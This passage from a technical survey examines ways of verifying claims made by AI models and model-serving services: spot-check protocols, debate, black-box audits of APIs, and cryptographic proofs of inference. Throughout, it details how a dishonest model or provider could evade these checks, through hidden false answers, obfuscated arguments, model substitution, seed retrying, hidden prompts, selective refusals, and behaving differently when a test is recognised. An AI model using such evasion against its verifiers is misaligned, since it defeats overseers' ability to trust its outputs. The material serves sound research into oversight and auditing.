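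The table compares these protocols with a variant for black boxes with a special structure and with the protocol of Guan and colleagues, in which the verifier restores the model to an earlier state before asking for each entry. The length of the input is n, and D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, except in the column for rounds, and assumes a fixed probability of error.

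| Protocol | Sound against | Consultations | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No sequential consultations | Any prover | 1/ε | about D | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Checksums | Any prover | d/ε | about dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Hash of the record | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree black box | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | about log n | n |
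| Restoring the model's state | Any prover that the verifier can restore | 1/ε | logarithmic in the size of the computation | 1/ε + n, after reading the program once |

The checksum protocol saves human time but may save little computer time. With ε = 0.01 and a chain of 100 steps, εℓD equals ℓ, so the verifier's running time grows at least as fast as the record's length. With a hash, the running time depends on that length only through logarithmic factors. The hash is usually the better choice if the assumption about computing power is acceptable.

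In all of these protocols, the prover must not know which answers the verifier will check, or it could put the wrong answers elsewhere. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) constructed a version for robust computations in which the prover sends one short proof and receives no questions. The verifier holds a secret key that determines which answers it checks. Goldwasser and Kalai also proved that a test with no secret key and no randomness of its own can't work in general with few consultations and short public parameters, even for a simple majority vote.

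### One consultation

The low-degree variant drops the robustness assumption and instead requires the black box to be a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point, so a black box that gives one wrong answer is wrong almost everywhere. Barbara and colleagues could not extend their impossibility proof to such black boxes, because it relies on two black boxes that differ in only one answer.

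Suppose the black box squares its input and the computation queries it at 2, 4 and 6. The true answers are 4, 16 and 36, but the prover tries to replace 16 with 17. The prover has to commit to a polynomial G for the questions and a polynomial F for the answers. It uses G(z) = 2z, which gives 2, 4 and 6 at z = 1, 2 and 3. The true answers would fit F(z) = 4z², but the prover needs F(z) = 3z² + 4z − 3 to get 4, 17 and 36 at the same points.

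The verifier now picks a random z, say 10. The prover must open G(10) = 20 and F(10) = 337. The verifier asks the black box about 20, gets 400, and rejects. The false curve meets the true one only at z = 1 and z = 3, so if the verifier picks z from 0 to 99, the prover has a 2% chance of escaping detection. In the real protocol, the verifier draws z from at least 2^128 values for 128-bit security, so one query to the black box is enough. The prover also has to show, with Kilian's protocol, that the computation reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers.

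The verifier's single query is almost never one that the computation would make. The owner of a database can still answer it, because a standard construction extends any table to a low-degree polynomial. This takes extra work, since the polynomial's value at a random point usually depends on the whole table. A human judge has no way to answer such a query. Chen and colleagues present the variant as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

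### Whether human judgement fits the assumptions

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of answers would not mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They have not measured the robustness of any real task, but list this as future work.

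Robustness may be hard to achieve, as the long contract example that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work on debate shows. A contract of 1,000 passages is correct only if every passage is. If one passage is wrong, a dishonest model can hide it with one wrong answer in 1,000, and 69 checks would miss that answer 93 per cent of the time.

Asking five people about each passage makes this slightly worse, because the model then has to falsify three answers out of 5,000 (0.06 per cent) instead of one out of 1,000 (0.1 per cent). The majority vote protects against mistakes by individual people, but it doesn't increase the share of answers that the model must falsify. Repetition would help if one question decided the result and the computation repeated it far more often than the others. Weakening the claim would also help. If the model claims that at least 99 per cent of the passages are correct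 when only 90 per cent are, it has to falsify at least 90 answers out of 1,000, and 69 checks would almost certainly find one of them.

In the theorems, the honest model can consult the human as often as the computation requires, but in practice it would have to predict most of the answers, since otherwise the human would do all the work that the protocol is meant to save. If it predicts 99 per cent of them correctly, all 200 spot checks succeed only about 13 per cent of the time, so the verifier usually rejects a true claim.

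The theorems also treat the human as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. A real person may answer differently on another day, or after a different series of questions. The human then behaves like an adaptive prover, and the true record is no longer well defined. If a person departs from their usual answers 5 per cent of the time, an honest record would pass 69 checks only about 3 per cent of the time, even if the model predicts those usual answers perfectly.

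A verifier can allow for both kinds of error if the computation is robust enough. Suppose the honest record disagrees with the human on 1 per cent of the questions, while a false claim requires at least 10 per cent of the answers to be wrong. If the verifier makes 100 checks and tolerates up to four disagreements, it rejects the honest model about 0.3 per cent of the time and accepts the false claim about 2.4 per cent of the time. The task must therefore tolerate a share of wrong answers well above the rate at which models mispredict people and people contradict themselves.

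Digital signatures can also authenticate the answers. In a second construction by Goldwasser and Kalai, the black box signs each question together with its answer, and the prover shows that every answer in the record has a valid signature. The computation then needn't be robust, and the verifier doesn't have to consult the black box. This suits a database or an online service. A human would have to provide a signed answer to every question, so the method would save no human effort. An inconsistent human would also create a new loophole, because the model could submit a question twice and use the more favorable signed answer.

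Chen and colleagues report no experiments with their protocols. When Guan and colleagues built theirs, they found no earlier implementation of a relativizing protocol to compare it with. Their black box was an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The computation queried the classifier on many random selections of pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. The largest version made 2^26 queries, or about 67 million, while the verifier needed about 76 to reach an error of 2^(−40). At that size, the verifier took 12 per cent as long as running the whole computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

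Such a small error from so few checks is possible only if a false result would require wrong answers to about 30 per cent of the questions, so these votes were not close. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and produces savings for a very robust computation. It used no human judges or language model, and the classifier, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same question.

### A second model that points out the error

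Supporters of debate deal with the black box by adding a second prover. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a debate can verify any polynomial-time computation with only a constant amount of human judgement. In the simplest case, one model writes out the computation, the other points to a step it disputes, and the human judges only that step.

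This works for the computation that checks whether the number of yeses is even, which no efficient protocol with a single prover can handle. If the first model gives one wrong answer among 1,000, the second identifies it, and the verifier needs only one consultation to check. The computation doesn't have to be robust, because the verifier doesn't rely on finding the error by chance.

The guarantee depends on the second model. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of them honest. If the second model misses the wrong answer or doesn't point it out, the human never sees that answer. A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument whose flaw is too hard for the opponent to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their theorems to computations that a human could verify by reading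 the full transcript. They leave open what happens if the human's answers are sometimes wrong, or if the models can only approximate them.

Debate also needs a form of robustness when the human's answers are random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes *cross-examination*, the version of debate for this case. At each step, the first model states the probability of the next bit in the computation. The second model either accepts this probability or stops the debate and disputes it, in which case the verifier consults the human to decide who is right.

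The verifier can only estimate a probability from repeated answers. With 10,000 answers to a question that divides people evenly, the standard error is still half a percentage point, so a lie of a tenth of a point would go unnoticed. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ. Such a computation can tolerate a small error in every answer, rather than the few large errors that an ε-robust one can tolerate.

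A designer can often estimate robustness before using a protocol, for example from the margin of a vote. Predicting whether one model will expose another's lies is harder, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But a spot check will probably miss a single bad passage in a contract, so a verifier with little human time has to rely on the opponent to find it.

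## Committing to a model's weights and checking each answer

A frozen language model is a short description of its answers to every possible prompt. If a model can answer questions about an argument with 10^30 steps, there are too many answers to hash, but anyone with the weights can hash those instead. At a billion bytes a second, a computer can hash a terabyte of weights into a 32-byte code in about 17 minutes.

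Before the verifier tosses its coins, the prover sends this code h, and the two sides fix a random seed s and a rule for choosing tokens. The answer at position i is then

π(i) = F(w, T(i), s), with H(w) = h,

where w stands for the weights, T(i) for the prompt that asks about position i, F for the model's computation and H for the hash function. This is the same kind of fixed text that stateless calls produce. The prover can't switch to other weights without finding a collision, but it can still send an answer that the weights didn't produce, so the verifier needs evidence for each answer. Suppose a false answer escapes detection with probability at most δ, and each check of the proof reads q positions. Then

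Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ ε + qδ + η,

where ε is the error of the PCP and η is the chance that the prover breaks the hash function. The publisher commits to the weights only once and, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out, can reuse the commitment in later audits.

An overseer that runs the weights on its own computer makes the stateless calls itself, so it needs neither the hash nor the evidence. An outside auditor or a customer sees only an interface. The service behind it could bypass the model and answer the triangle questions with a short script that returns "red" first and "blue" second.

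### Whether services run the model they advertise

A company that sells access to a model can save money by running a smaller model instead, or by rounding the original model's weights to fewer bits. Customers see only the output text, so several audits have tried to detect such changes from that text.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a service and to a copy of the published weights, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They compared the answers character by character. If the service runs the published model, an answer from the service and one from the copy should match in as many places, on average, as two answers from the same source. In simulations with known changes, such as coarser rounding or a hidden watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent.

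Tests in summer 2024 found that 11 of 31 endpoints (one model offered by one company) for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. A difference doesn't prove deception, since it could come from rounding or a wrong setting. But some differences were large, and one company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test ranks that answer among 100 from a local copy of the model, by how unexpected each answer's words are under the local model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The prompts came from ordinary users, which makes the test harder for a service to recognise. The test still missed almost all 8-bit versions of two of the three models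 tried, and Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method.

Unofficial resellers have the highest failure rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. They used a fingerprinting program that sends each endpoint a set of questions and picks the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints failed. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the researchers ran themselves, the program wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. With that rate of false alarms, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average.

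Passing a fingerprint check is less reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical examination questions was about 37 per cent through them and 84 per cent through Google's own service.

Providers can also replace the model for only some requests. This is hard to detect because honest providers choose their own temperatures and hidden instructions, which also change the text. When *API-TAIL* (2026) allowed for such differences, two earlier tests never detected a service that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with another model. Its own test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely under the advertised model. It detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous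 version of the same model, it never detected the substitution.

Text audits can't tell a verifier whether a service is safe for the triangle test. Soundness doesn't depend on which model the service runs, so a service that always substitutes the same cheaper model is still a fixed oracle. A service could also pass every text audit and depart from its model only on the forty questions of the triangle test, so the verifier needs evidence about those particular answers.

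Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment identifies particular weights, not a product name, so a customer who cares which model it is paying for also needs someone to vouch that the hash belongs to the advertised model. If customers' answers come with proofs for the same hash as the auditor's, the service can't use a better model for audits than for customers, though the model itself may still recognise a test.

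### Turning a model's run into equations

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that weights with hash h turn a given prompt into a given answer. The provider may want to keep the weights secret.

The prover first writes the run as a long list of arithmetic conditions. Most of a model's work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Suppose a tiny layer turns the inputs 5 and 6 into 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39, but the prover claims 17 and 40. The verifier picks random multipliers, say 7 and 9, to combine the two conditions into one. The claimed outputs give 7·17 + 9·40 = 479. The combined weights are 7·1 + 9·3 = 34 and 7·2 + 9·4 = 50, which give 34·5 + 50·6 = 470. The two totals differ, so the claim is false.

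In a real layer, one random combination covers thousands of outputs. The sum-checking protocol then reduces checking this combination to checking a single value of a polynomial that encodes the committed weights, so the verifier never has to read the weights. For rounding and other steps that aren't multiplication or addition, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides have agreed on.

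These systems calculate modulo a prime number p. If p were 101, a true result of 120 would satisfy the same conditions as 19, so the prover could continue with the wrong number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by limiting the size of every number so that no result can reach p. It uses a relatively small prime, about 2.1 billion, because small primes make proofs faster to compute.

A proof of this kind also needs a function with exactly one right answer, but the usual arithmetic of language models gives slightly different results in different batches. Solberg therefore converts each model to use only whole numbers, and the service has to run the converted version. The converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school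 mathematics. The conversion doesn't weaken soundness, because the commitment covers the converted model.

In 2024 Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. Newer systems handle larger models. The table compares a measurement of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) with Solberg's figures for his own system, Sable, and for Anthropic's FlashProve. The hardware and the amount of text differ between rows.

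| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One full run | 388.3 s | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A full run on 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | The next token after each of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | 18.8 MB per request |

Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, which is enough for a short answer such as a colour but not for an essay. An optional, less strict check covers whole replies.

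Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price and speed, forty triangle questions would take about an hour and cost $2.56, compared with about four hours for encrypted questions to a model a quarter of the size. Verifying each proof takes another 19 seconds on one processor core. Provers without graphics processors are much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

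Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends the current system for open models. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the weights.

### Proving a random few layers

A prover can save work by proving only part of each run. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 sections. Their prover commits to the values that pass from each section to the next. The verifier then chooses three sections at random, and the prover proves those three along with the first and last, which contain the prompt and the answer. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory and produced a proof of 4.34 MiB.

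If exactly one of the 161 middle sections is false, the verifier has a 3 in 161 chance of choosing it, or about 1.9 per cent. Lim and Yong calculate that catching it with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits. They warn that the random choice must come from the verifier or some other outside source. Otherwise the prover can retry in private, as under Fiat–Shamir, until the choice misses the false section. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

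Suppose the committed weights colour the triangle's corners A red, B blue and C red. When the verifier picks edge CA, the service changes one answer to "blue" by inserting a false internal state in one middle section of the run and computing the rest correctly. The run has no PCP encoding, so one false section leaves all the others correct, and the service escapes detection 158 times out of 161. It needs to do this in a third of the checks, so it passes each check with probability 160/161. After twenty checks, the verifier still accepts the false claim 88 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent if it requires full proofs.

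*NanoZK* (2026) also splits the run into layers but proves all of them, which lets several machines work at once. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to every intermediate value with a hash tree and opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the verification 12.44 milliseconds, but an error elsewhere in the network can go undetected.

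Lim and Yong also saved time by putting several requests into one run, with a mask that stops each request from using the others' text. Proving twelve requests together was 6.5 times faster than proving them separately. A PCP verifier could put all its questions into such a run. If a full proof covered the mask, it would also show that no question influenced the answer to another.

### Fingerprints and recomputed tokens

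An auditor with a copy of the weights can check answers by running the model again. The auditor can feed in the whole answer at once instead of generating it token by token. According to *DiFR* (2025), this often lets the model process three to five times as many tokens per second.

The second run won't match the first exactly. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size alone changed 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the tokens from two small Llama models. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, an honest answer of 300 tokens would match completely only about 22 per cent of the time, so an auditor has to tolerate a few mismatches.

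*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the service sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the auditor compares it with values from its own run. In the developers' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprints took less than a thousandth of the space of the values. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the method while training a model with the help of computers that the organisers didn't control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The organisers could save more time by checking only a random sample, because the computers' owners didn't know which answers would be checked and lost rewards if they cheated.

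*DiFR* lets the auditor either compare compressed internal values or use a random seed shared with the service to work out which token the service should have chosen at each position.

TOPLOC's perfect score covers only the changes its developers tried. In theory, a prover that chooses its own weights could instead train a model whose scores for "red" and "blue" are almost tied at every corner. Either colour would then look like the result of ordinary rounding, and the prover could give whichever one passes the check.

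The auditor can prevent this by using the colour from its own run instead of the service's. An exact proof such as Sable's also prevents it, but some cryptographic proofs allow slight variation. Lim and Yong's system accepts a range of values in some steps, and they have not proved that every value in the range leads to the same tokens.

The larger limitation is that the auditor needs the weights. A company with a closed model would have to give them to an auditor it trusts, and customers would have to trust the auditor too.

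### What a certified answer leaves open

Suppose a service commits to its weights and proves every answer in full. If the verifier's prompts name the edge, a model that calls the alphabetically first corner red and the other blue still passes every check, and all forty proofs are valid. With Sable, a false proof would have had about a 2^(−103) chance of passing. The verifier still accepts the false claim about the triangle every time, because each proof shows only that an answer came from the weights and the prompt.

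A service can also cheat with a certified model if it can choose a new random seed for each call. If the model gives red and blue equal probability, the service can try seeds until it gets the colour it wants, which takes two attempts on average. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the customer supplies.

Many services add instructions that customers can't see. To keep them secret, a service might prove only that the model produced its answer from *some* hidden text followed by the question. It could then put "Answer red" before the first question and "Answer blue" before the second. To rule this out, the service has to hash the hidden text before the verifier tosses its coins, and prove that every call used that text.

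Saved memories, retrieved documents and tool results need the same treatment. A service can put a whole database into a hash tree and open only the passages it gives the model. But if it can choose those passages freely, it can pick one that mentions red for the first question and one that mentions blue for the second. The proof therefore has to cover the search as well as the model's run.

A service can also refuse to answer. The model receives one question at a time, but the service receives them all, so it can report a fault whenever the verifier picks the edge where its colouring fails. If the verifier responds by picking a different edge, the false claim passes every check that the service completes. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusals to whoever runs the audit. On the triangle, the verifier can instead repeat the same two questions until it has both answers, and count the check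 as failed if they never arrive.
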